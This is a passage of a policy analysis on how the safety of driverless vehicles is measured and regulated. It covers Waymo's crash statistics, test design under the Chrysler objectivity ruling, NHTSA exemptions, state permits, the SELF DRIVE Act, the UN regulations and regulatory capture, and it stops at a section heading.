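Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman uses the same reasoning for his rule of thumb that it takes about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million.

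In 2016 this was a strong argument that nobody could prove a system safe by driving it before selling it. It still holds for a newcomer, but the largest fleet has caught up with the number. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025.

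That is not conclusive, partly because the formula assumes no deaths. After one death, whoever caused it, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, assuming the same human death rate. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not directly measure the death rate.

The target also depends on which human rate is chosen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at the 2022 figure of 1.34 the requirement falls to about 224 million miles. Local data can change it much more. A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used human crash records from Waymo's cities that work out at about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That count leaves out freeways and includes every vehicle in a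 crash, so it does not measure deaths per mile. At that rate, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. A company could halve its target by choosing a different benchmark, and both would be defensible.

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven on many versions of its software, and a new version could have a fault that none of the earlier ones had. Anyone who treats the total as evidence about the current version is assuming that updates rarely make the software worse.

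### The crash record so far

Less severe crashes happen more often, so researchers can draw conclusions from them sooner. Waymo's own comparison, the largest and most recent, covers those 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have over the same distance, or about 3 compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 93 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169.

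Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires. It calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo publishes the underlying files, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

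Waymo employees did most of this work, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the same federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the ADS, which left 736. They then read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

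The result was 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Waymo had 81 percent fewer crashes in which someone was hurt. It had no fatal crashes, but that is almost no evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate, because a fleet that matched the human rate would have had about a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

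The results vary more by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin. The Austin figure means little because, as Collision Repair Mag points out, it rests on about 555,000 miles. For San Francisco, Waymo reports a much larger reduction of 90 percent in injury crashes. Some of the gap comes from measuring different crashes in different years. But IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo reweights its comparison to reflect people driving in the dense parts of the city, where crashes are more common. Waymo's approach is probably fairer here, although it depends on a model that takes outsiders some effort to check.

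*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looks for weaknesses in the federal data. One is that robotaxis are often empty, as they were in 52 percent of the driverless crashes, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. Among comparable crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 percent of the human-driven ones. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers aboard, so empty seats explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. That part of the difference still benefits the public if fewer people are on the road to be hurt, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

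Jang's other main finding is that companies, which write the crash narratives themselves, leave out a good deal. Jang had a language model judge from the narratives which crashes were worth reporting to the police. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model answered no and the narrative didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers relied on the same narratives, though they read them personally and counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Even if they had missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate.

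The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers on city streets is strong. Insurance records, which do not depend on crash narratives, also support this. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88 percent lower and bodily injury claims 92 percent lower than for the overall driving population.

Almost no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for Tesla or Zoox. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also caution that crashing less often than the human average does not make a system "safe", since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

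A company that wanted better statistics could add miles on quiet streets or at quiet times of day. Waymo's adjustment cannot correct for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. A company could also choose which crashes to emphasize. In June 2025 Waymo (2025) refocused its public figures on the most severe outcomes. There are good reasons to do that, since severe crashes matter most and police records of them are more complete, but Waymo also does best on these figures.

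### Safety cases

A safety case can combine all of this evidence. The developer describes the system and its operational design domain, lists what could go wrong, makes a claim about each hazard and supports it with track results, simulation or road data. A reviewer from the company, a regulator or an independent assessor then judges whether the argument holds. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its software is ready. It says its crash statistics are a check after deployment and do not establish that the system is safe enough.

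This is the only one of the four methods in which the developer must explain why the system should cope with situations that nobody has staged. It also relies the most on the developer. The document will not include a hazard the company overlooked, and the reviewer sees mainly the evidence the company selected. A company can do better in the review by narrowing its claims to those it can support, setting a threshold after seeing the results, or hiring better writers. A reviewer with enough time and access to the raw data could catch most of these problems, but one with only the document probably could not.

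### Why a manufacturer must be able to predict the result

Courts have strictly interpreted the Safety Act's requirement of objective terms. The main case is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). NHTSA had ordered carmakers to protect passengers in a crash without relying on them to wear seat belts, which in practice meant airbags. Compliance depended on forces measured in a crash dummy, and the agency took the dummy's specifications from an SAE document.

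The document allowed the dummy's neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the force on the head. It also specified the chest and skull loosely. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. SAE's own subcommittee had said that the document described a research tool and should serve only as a guide. NHTSA offered not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if the agency concluded that the dummies had caused the difference in results. The judges called this assurance "illusory" because a company's compliance would then depend on an official's opinion.

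The court held that a test is objective if it can produce identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated, follows a rational procedure, and relies on measuring instruments rather than people's opinions. It rejected the specified test dummy and told NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a better dummy. Its main reason was that manufacturers certify their own cars and face penalties for selling noncompliant ones, so they have to know that the government's test will produce the same result as theirs.

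Judge Miller dissented in part. He thought that "objective" should mean only "measurable" and that the Act treats a standard and the method of checking compliance as separate things. On his reading, NHTSA could issue a driving standard first and perfect the test later. He also warned that the majority's definition would rule out anything a person judges by eye, such as whether a dummy's arm leaves the car in a rollover. Because he was in the minority, a driving standard will have to satisfy the majority's definition, at least in that circuit.

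This creates a statistical problem. Suppose NHTSA required 59 clean runs. A vehicle that fails once in 100 runs could pass at the manufacturer's track and still have an almost 50 percent chance of failing at the government's. To be 99 percent sure of passing, the manufacturer would need a failure rate of about one in 6,000. Morrison's goal of certainty for manufacturers therefore pushes NHTSA towards short tests with generous margins, which reveal the least about rare failures.

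### Fixed, randomized and secret tests

A fixed test, in which NHTSA publishes which bus, speed, distance and lighting it will use, would be the easiest to defend in court but also the easiest to train for. This hardly matters for brakes, because a car built to stop quickly on a test track will stop quickly elsewhere. But driving depends much more on recognizing things, and software that recognizes one bus perfectly may miss another.

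For a randomized test, the rule would list ranges of conditions, and NHTSA would draw a combination from them for each test. The ranges might cover any approach speed from 15 to 45 miles per hour, either direction of travel, day or night, and any of a dozen bus models. A company could still train its vehicles for the test, but it would have to train them on the whole range, which is close to teaching them the skill. If a vehicle failed, the laboratory could record the combination and run it again, so the results would be repeatable in the sense that *Chrysler* requires. FMVSS No. 127 already sets its braking requirements over ranges of speed.

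Manufacturers would probably object that they cannot certify a vehicle for a randomized test when they cannot try every combination themselves. Five conditions with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations, more than any manufacturer could run on a track. NHTSA would have a reasonable reply if it kept the ranges modest and could show that existing vehicles handle the hardest combinations. The test could probably survive a court challenge, though courts have not yet had a driving standard to review.

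Secret scenarios protect best against training for the test, but they are also the hardest to defend legally. A manufacturer cannot certify its vehicle against a procedure it has never seen, and carmakers made almost exactly this complaint in 1972. An FMVSS that required vehicles to pass a secret test would very likely fail in court. NHTSA could still use one where certification does not depend on the result, for example in published consumer ratings or to decide which companies to investigate. A bad result might also help support a defect case.

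### Performance tests now, or safety cases first

Auto Innovators and NHTSA want an objective performance standard, but others think it is too early for one. Marc Scribner, a transportation analyst at the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, said in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* that "there isn't agreement yet on what an appropriate performance standard is" or on how to test it. He was discussing the truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act, and he welcomed the bill's use of safety cases.

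His concern is serious. If NHTSA picks the wrong skills to test, companies will focus on those, and a federal standard takes years to amend. Nobody has shown that a vehicle's score on track tests predicts its crash rate, and nobody can yet show this across the industry because only one company publishes useful mileage data.

Safety cases are also hard to judge objectively. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* examines the draft SELF DRIVE Act of January 2026, which would make NHTSA issue a standard requiring a safety case. The draft lists competencies the safety case must cover, including responding to emergency vehicles and school buses, but it uses words such as "appropriately", "sufficient" and "likely". A manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether a response was appropriate and have no measurement to settle it. Unless Congress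 writes an exception to the Safety Act's objectivity requirement, NHTSA could fairly easily enforce a rule that companies have a safety case, but would have difficulty enforcing one that the argument be good.

The disagreement is partly about whether everyone agrees on the right behavior for any driving skill. For some skills, they clearly do. For example, state laws require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children (with exceptions such as on some divided roads), and instruments can measure whether a vehicle stopped.

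Waymo's school bus failures are the best argument for starting with a few tests now. Crash statistics are a poor way to find this kind of fault, because a car that drives past a stopped bus usually hits nobody. Waymo's cars could have kept doing this while the company's injury figures improved. Waymo was already using a safety case, which did not prevent the failures. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in Smart Cities Dive for judging these vehicles on data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. That is good advice for assessing overall safety, but it works less well for a specific duty that a vehicle can neglect many times before anyone gets hurt.

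Whether a track test would have caught the problem depends on how often the cars failed and in what circumstances. If they failed at one bus in 20, a test of 59 varied runs would have had a 95 percent chance of catching it. If they failed at one in 1,000, the chance would have been about 6 percent. If the fault appeared only in a particular arrangement, such as a bus half hidden behind a truck, a fixed test without the truck would always have missed it, but a randomized test that included trucks would have had a good chance of catching it.

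Construction zones are harder to test because crews arrange cones, barrels, signs and flaggers differently at every site and may move them overnight. A test with one row of cones would catch a vehicle that ignores cones, but might miss one that misreads a closed lane at freeway speed. NHTSA could choose layouts at random from the standard arrangements in the federal manual on traffic signs and road markings, and measure only whether the vehicle enters the closed area and how fast it is going. That test would be objective, but it would not show how the vehicle responds to a flagger directing traffic into what is normally the wrong lane.

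The test would also have had to include freeways, which Waymo added after years on city streets. Waymo's published crash comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it offers little help in judging freeway driving. A robotaxi's software and territory can also change many times after its manufacturer certifies it. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version of an ADS. A track-test standard would need a similar requirement, but repeating every test for every update would be so expensive that companies would either update less often, including to fix faults, or press for a shorter test.

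## Who decides that a vehicle passes

A failed test keeps a vehicle off the road only if someone with the power to act sees the result. In the United States, the manufacturer decides whether its own vehicle passes, and officials may check it later. Most other large car markets require an official's approval first. The table compares the main arrangements, including one that Congress has not passed.

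| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | Who can say no, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | NHTSA (nobody yet, for driving) | The manufacturer, with later checks by NHTSA | The manufacturer, and NHTSA if it asks | NHTSA, once vehicles are on the market |
| US exemption | NHTSA, company by company | The manufacturer | NHTSA, and the public in redacted form | NHTSA, before commercial use and afterwards |
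| California permits | Two state agencies | The company | The agencies, and the public in part | Either agency, before service and afterwards |
| Texas authorization | The legislature, as a list of statements to make | The company | The state, which gets the statements | The state, mostly afterwards |
| SELF DRIVE Act (proposed) | The manufacturer, on topics Congress lists | The manufacturer | NHTSA, on request | NHTSA, once vehicles are on the market |
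| UN regulation in type-approval countries | A UN forum of governments, with industry input | The manufacturer, with an audit and checks | The approval authority | The authority, before sale and afterwards |
| European Union | The European Commission and member states | The manufacturer and an appointed laboratory | The approval authority | The authority, before sale; member states, on where vehicles may drive |
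| United Kingdom (not yet fully in force) | The transport secretary | The company and government agencies | The government | The transport secretary, before use; local authorities, for taxi-like services |
| China | Ministries and a national standards committee | Approved laboratories | The industry ministry | The ministry, before sale; local authorities, on road use |

### Self-certification and recalls

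In 2022 Zoox self-certified a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, declaring that it met every applicable federal standard. In 2023 the company began carrying employees in the taxi on public roads in California. Zoox told NHTSA in a letter that it had set out to design a compliant vehicle "from the beginning". NHTSA had doubts and opened an inquiry in 2023.

The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicle complied, and NHTSA then closed the inquiry. The exemption covered only individually listed vehicles and ruled out paid rides. By then, Zoox had relied on its own declaration for more than two years to keep on the road a vehicle that NHTSA suspected of breaking the standards. That dispute was about equipment, which anyone can inspect, so one about whether software yields properly to pedestrians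 would presumably take longer.

Tesla may also certify its own car without manual controls, the Cybercab. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that Tesla has not sought approval and is counting on the government to remove the rules in its way. According to InsideEVs, Tesla would need an approval like the one Zoox has. Whether it does may depend on timing, because a car without pedals needs an exemption or a design that satisfies the old text until NHTSA finishes amending the standards. After that, it may need neither.

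Manufacturers would run any federal driving test themselves, but others will help NHTSA write it. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, published in July 2026, announced a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE, to gather data for the standard. The same affiliate runs the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group that wants NHTSA to build its guidance on industry practice. Three years from July 2026 is later than Morrison's target of January 2029, so the agency will have to write much of the rule from partial results or miss the target.

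Once vehicles are in use, NHTSA's main tool is the recall, and the manufacturer usually decides first whether one is needed. It must notify the agency within five working days of concluding that its product has a safety defect. If it doesn't reach that conclusion, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the company can fight in court.

A recent recall decision took only 17 days. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the company told NHTSA five days later, as its exemption required, and that its own safety committee decided to recall the software on July 7, after talks with the agency. Zoox found no other event of this kind and no injuries.

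That is a good result for an after-the-fact system, but it depended on the exemption. The car apparently hit nothing, so the general order on crash reports probably would not have covered the incident, and a company without an exemption could have kept it to itself.

### Exemptions

For a general exemption, known as part 555 after its place in the regulations, a manufacturer must establish one of four grounds, which NHTSA sets out in its July notice:

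- Compliance would cause the company substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help it develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would do the same for a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- The standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as compliant ones.

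The agency must also publish the application, take comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

Zoox applied on the fourth ground. NHTSA (2026) published its application in March and granted it on July 31, exempting its vehicles from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and crash protection. The exemption lasts two years and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each, compared with the 105 it had at the time (NHTSA 2026). The decision was quick compared with past ones. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle and never received one. NHTSA (2020) had granted one to Nuro for a delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

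People who commented on Nuro's request had asked how much the software's driving ability should count. In the Zoox decision, NHTSA gave it little weight in the legal finding. The agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. It therefore compares the vehicle with a compliant car on measures such as stopping distance. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that this acknowledgment would help Tesla certify its own vehicle because it excludes the driving software from the question of compliance.

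NHTSA regulates how an exempted vehicle drives through adjustable conditions attached to the exemption. It now puts the detailed terms in a separate "operational authorization" for each company. The first authorization comes with the exemption, and later ones can change the terms at the manufacturer's request or after a safety problem. In an interview in Carrier Management (2026), Morrison said that Zoox's systems exceeded what a compliant vehicle must do, but that the agency still wanted assurance about the driving software. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

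The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, had asked NHTSA to go further and approve any change to the operational design domain in advance (TTD, 2026). It also wanted data on malfunctions and on each time a remote worker had to intervene, which would reveal faults well before they caused a crash.

Operational authorizations are probably the federal government's strongest control over how a driverless vehicle is used, and also the least public. The law requires a comment period on the application, but NHTSA's account of the later authorizations includes no such step, and the agency values them because it can change them quickly. Since the terms are written for one company at a time, two similar companies can also get different terms. That may be justified if one system drives better, but a rival or a city would have trouble finding out the reason.

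This oversight also misses the largest fleet. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo has needed no exemption for its driverless service.

The same July announcement included a rule that lets exemptions cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect, which suits companies like Zoox that already have fleets. NHTSA is also reviewing a request from Robomart, which wants to run a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

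Congress could expand the exemption. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed in a January draft to raise the limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. A company can serve a few cities with 2,500 vehicles a year while NHTSA watches, but with 90,000 it could sell a mass-market product, and NHTSA's private terms for that company would serve much the same purpose as a national standard. The limit was still 2,500 when Zoox received its exemption.

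### State permits

A federal exemption allows a vehicle to depart from a safety standard, but it does not give the company the right to carry passengers in a particular state. In California, Zoox still needed permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission before it could charge for rides. The DMV decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless vehicles, and companies normally test first. The commission handles passenger service. Both agencies review what the company submits about its testing, operating area and emergency plans, but neither gives the software a standard driving test.

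California has used its permit system to take a company's driverless cars off the road. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying in part that the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled its software in November. The state acted first because it only had to suspend a permit, while NHTSA would have had to establish a defect.

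A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless vehicles on the road without a special permit if they were insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic law. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law introduced an authorization for commercial driverless service. To get one, a company must state in writing to the state DMV, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. The department doesn't test these claims, but it can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

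Texas mainly relies on the company's assurances and the state's power to step in later, while California asks for evidence at each stage. Nobody has shown that either approach leads to fewer crashes. The comparison is difficult because Waymo operates in both states, and whatever it fixes to satisfy California presumably benefits Texans too.

The Nevada Transportation Authority gave Zoox a permit as an "autonomous vehicle network company" and can add to the permit's conditions later. States are also writing rules for driverless trucks. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as the trucks move from testing to deployment. A few legislatures have considered rules on hardware, as in a New Jersey bill on sensors.

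### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and Debbie Dingell (D-Michigan) have been trying to pass a federal law on automated vehicles since 2017. Latta introduced the latest version, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, on February 5. It would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle with one, without a safety case supporting the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury.

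The safety case would have to describe the hardware, the software, the operational design domain and the methods the company used to find hazards. It would also have to state the "acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer", so each company would set and defend its own pass mark. By September 30, 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for every version of an ADS. The agency could add objective requirements for the safety case's contents and write standards that define the competencies more precisely.

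The bill's list of competencies covers most of what a licensed driver does. The system must be able to recognize the limits of its operational design domain, come to a safe stop when necessary, respond to pedestrians and cyclists, deal with emergency vehicles and school buses, and comply with state and local traffic law. The traffic law requirement would leave the states some influence, because a company whose cars drive past stopped school buses in Texas would have trouble claiming in a federal safety case that they obey Texas law.

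No official would have to approve a safety case before the vehicle went on sale. NHTSA would see the document on request, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected at a January hearing that companies would not have to submit it routinely. Supporters fairly reply that approval by an agency with no agreed measure of a good safety case could take years and prove little. A middle course would be for companies to file every safety case and for NHTSA to read those it chooses. Filing would delay no one, and it would record what the company claimed before anything went wrong.

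A second part of the bill would create a national crash repository to replace NHTSA's present reporting order for these vehicles. Companies would report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, an airbag deployment or an injury that needed hospital treatment. They would also report every quarter how many miles they had driven with the ADS engaged, which would allow outsiders to work out crash rates for companies other than Waymo. However, they would report only totals, without the breakdown by location that the IIHS researchers wanted, and the mileage requirement would end after five years. The repository would also leave out faults that cause no crash, such as Waymo's school bus failures or the stalled cars that Representative Lori Trahan raised at the hearing, which blocked traffic during a blackout in San Francisco.

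The third part is preemption. Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state or city could prohibit it from selling the vehicle or putting it into interstate commerce. States also could not require their own reports on the crashes the repository covers. They would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion. Whether or not this lowered the safety bar, it would change who can block a vehicle. According to Sidley's analysis of the draft, states might still regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. California could then be unable to refuse a company at the start but able to stop it after a bad crash.

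The bill would also expand a less-noticed way to operate vehicles that don't meet the standards. Since 2015, carmakers that were already certifying vehicles have been able to test noncompliant ones on public roads without applying for an exemption, but newer companies have not. The bill would let any ADS manufacturer do this, removing an advantage the law gives incumbents, and would let NHTSA authorize limited paid service during testing. NHTSA could cap the number of vehicles to keep testing from becoming ordinary deployment.

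On February 10 the House subcommittee responsible for vehicle safety approved the bill 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell withdrew as a sponsor and voted against it, and that preemption and thin data reporting drove the opposition. She still expected the parties to agree eventually, but by mid-June the full committee had not reached an agreement. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the committee had approved a separate vehicle safety package with no major provisions on automated vehicles. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill for both cars and trucks.

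The SELF DRIVE Act's best chance of passing was as part of the wider transport bill, BUILD America 250, which has its own section on trucks and passed committee 62 to 2. In July, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the House would not vote on the wider bill before the August recess. Congress then extended the existing transport law to December 11, which postponed the hardest questions, about money, until after the midterm elections (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). The SELF DRIVE Act's first deadline, for the crash repository, was September 30, 2026, so even a quick agreement would need new dates.

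### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the same rules on automated driving in two legal forms, because some governments approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement on type approval, such as the EU countries and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

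The two have the same core, which Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) summarize in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*:

- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling hazards, from design until the vehicles leave service. Someone must audit it, and the obligations reach suppliers and software developers.
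- It must test the ADS in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads, across the operational design domain. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. This deals with the problem that a simulator can repeat the same error a million times.
- It must submit a safety case showing that the system presents no unreasonable risk.
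- It must watch the vehicles in use, report critical events promptly and send in safety data every year. Reportable events include emergency maneuvers and driving outside the operational design domain as well as collisions, and the vehicle must carry a data recorder.

The rules are also written for software that does not keep learning and changing how it drives once it is in the vehicle, and they require a way to shut the ADS down remotely.

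The safety level must at least match that of a "competent and careful human driver". This benchmark is stricter than the average driver and, on paper, stricter than the truck section of BUILD America 250, which would require a truck to be at least as safe as a human-driven one. But nobody has measured how often a competent and careful driver crashes, so the result depends heavily on who judges the comparison. According to the GlobalAutoRegs record of a March meeting, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

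In a type-approval country, the approval authority or a technical service it appoints does the auditing, and other members of the 1958 agreement must then accept the approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a January meeting at which the Swiss delegate asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also bound countries that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. This spares small countries the cost of hiring specialists. It also means that one authority's approval can give a manufacturer access to many markets, and the manufacturer has some freedom to choose which authority to approach.

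The global version leaves the auditing to each country. The United States has no approval authority for cars, so if NHTSA adopted the text, it would have to audit companies itself, let them hire an auditor, or accept their own claims of compliance. An auditor paid by the company could have a conflict of interest, a problem on which there is evidence from other industries.

The United States can still decline to adopt the text after voting for it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it would then give the UN forum written notice of the reason. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that has not finished its adoption process after a year is also asked to report annually on its progress. The United States had more power in the vote itself, because a global regulation needs consensus and it could have blocked the text by voting against it.

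NHTSA would struggle to turn the text into an FMVSS as it stands, because judging whether a safety case is good enough is not an objective test in the sense of *Chrysler*. The agency seems to know this. Five weeks after the vote, it described its own planned standard as the world's first that could meet the Safety Act's "strict objectivity requirements". NHTSA could still borrow parts that an inspector can check, such as the data recorder or the deadlines for reports. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs worldwide and governs motor sport, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

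### Approval before sale: the European Union, Britain and China

The European Union had its own rules four years before the UN did. Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying passengers or goods in a defined area, driving between fixed hubs, and automated parking. The European Commission drafted it with a working group that included industry, and a committee of member states had to agree. The manufacturer submits its safety documents to a national approval authority. A technical service then audits the safety management system and runs tests on a track and on public roads. The technical service is usually a private testing company that the authority has appointed and the manufacturer pays.

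The first version of the EU's approval rules limited most passenger cars to 1,500 of each type a year, fewer than an American company can deploy under an exemption, although the Commission has since promised to loosen the limit. Approval covers the vehicle, but member states decide where it may drive. In Germany, for example, a state authority must also approve the operating area. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon, which would require any car at Level 3 or above to comply before it could be sold.

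Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorizes a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Each authorized vehicle needs a company that answers for how it drives, and a service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The secretary must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups, then publish a statement of safety principles that defines "safely" and put it before Parliament. The Act itself requires authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

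The British law also addresses who controls the evidence. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds what the law requires. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The local licensing authority must consent to taxi-like services, so a city keeps a veto it would not have in Texas. These powers remain largely untested. The government opened the way for passenger pilots in 2026 and plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

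China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models before sale. In December 2025 it approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, each for particular roads in one city and below a set speed. Local authorities decide where driverless taxis may operate. China is also writing a mandatory national standard for automated driving. At the January UN meeting, its delegate said the standard drew on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese system.

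A national committee on vehicle standards drafts such rules for the ministry, with carmakers and suppliers in its working groups. The committee's secretariat is based at the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, a state-owned company that also runs test laboratories and the country's main crash-rating program. The company's experience should help it write tests that laboratories can run, but it also earns money from carmakers who need to pass them.

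## How a regulator comes to depend on the companies it regulates

Taxpayers fund NHTSA, so it doesn't need carmakers' business in the way China's test laboratories do, but it depends on the companies in other ways. It learns about most crashes of automated vehicles from reports the companies write, and it competes with them for the same few specialists. It also answers to a president and a Congress whom the companies can lobby and whose campaigns their owners can fund. Companies can capture an agency through information, staff or politics, but an agency that relies heavily on an industry can still act against it.

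### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries trade for regulation that benefits them. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out its rivals or help it hold up prices, and the industry can offer votes and money in return. The public usually loses out because each person has so little at stake. If a rule costs each of the roughly 240 million licensed American drivers one dollar and five companies split the proceeds equally, each company gains $48 million. That is enough to hire many lawyers to defend the rule, while few drivers would write a letter to save a dollar.

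Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones, as did states where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a highway department acting in the public interest would.

A rule that an industry likes is not necessarily evidence of capture, although that inference became tempting after Stigler. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained why in *Protection without Capture* (2004), a paper on drug approval. An honest regulator learns about a company from its earlier products, so it has fewer doubts about an established company and approves its new products sooner. The result looks like favoritism even if nobody has influenced the regulator.

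Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and finally show that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which it still does some good but less than it should. Studies that compare comments with final rules mostly address whether policy moved, and provide much less evidence about the public interest.

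### How NHTSA learns about crashes

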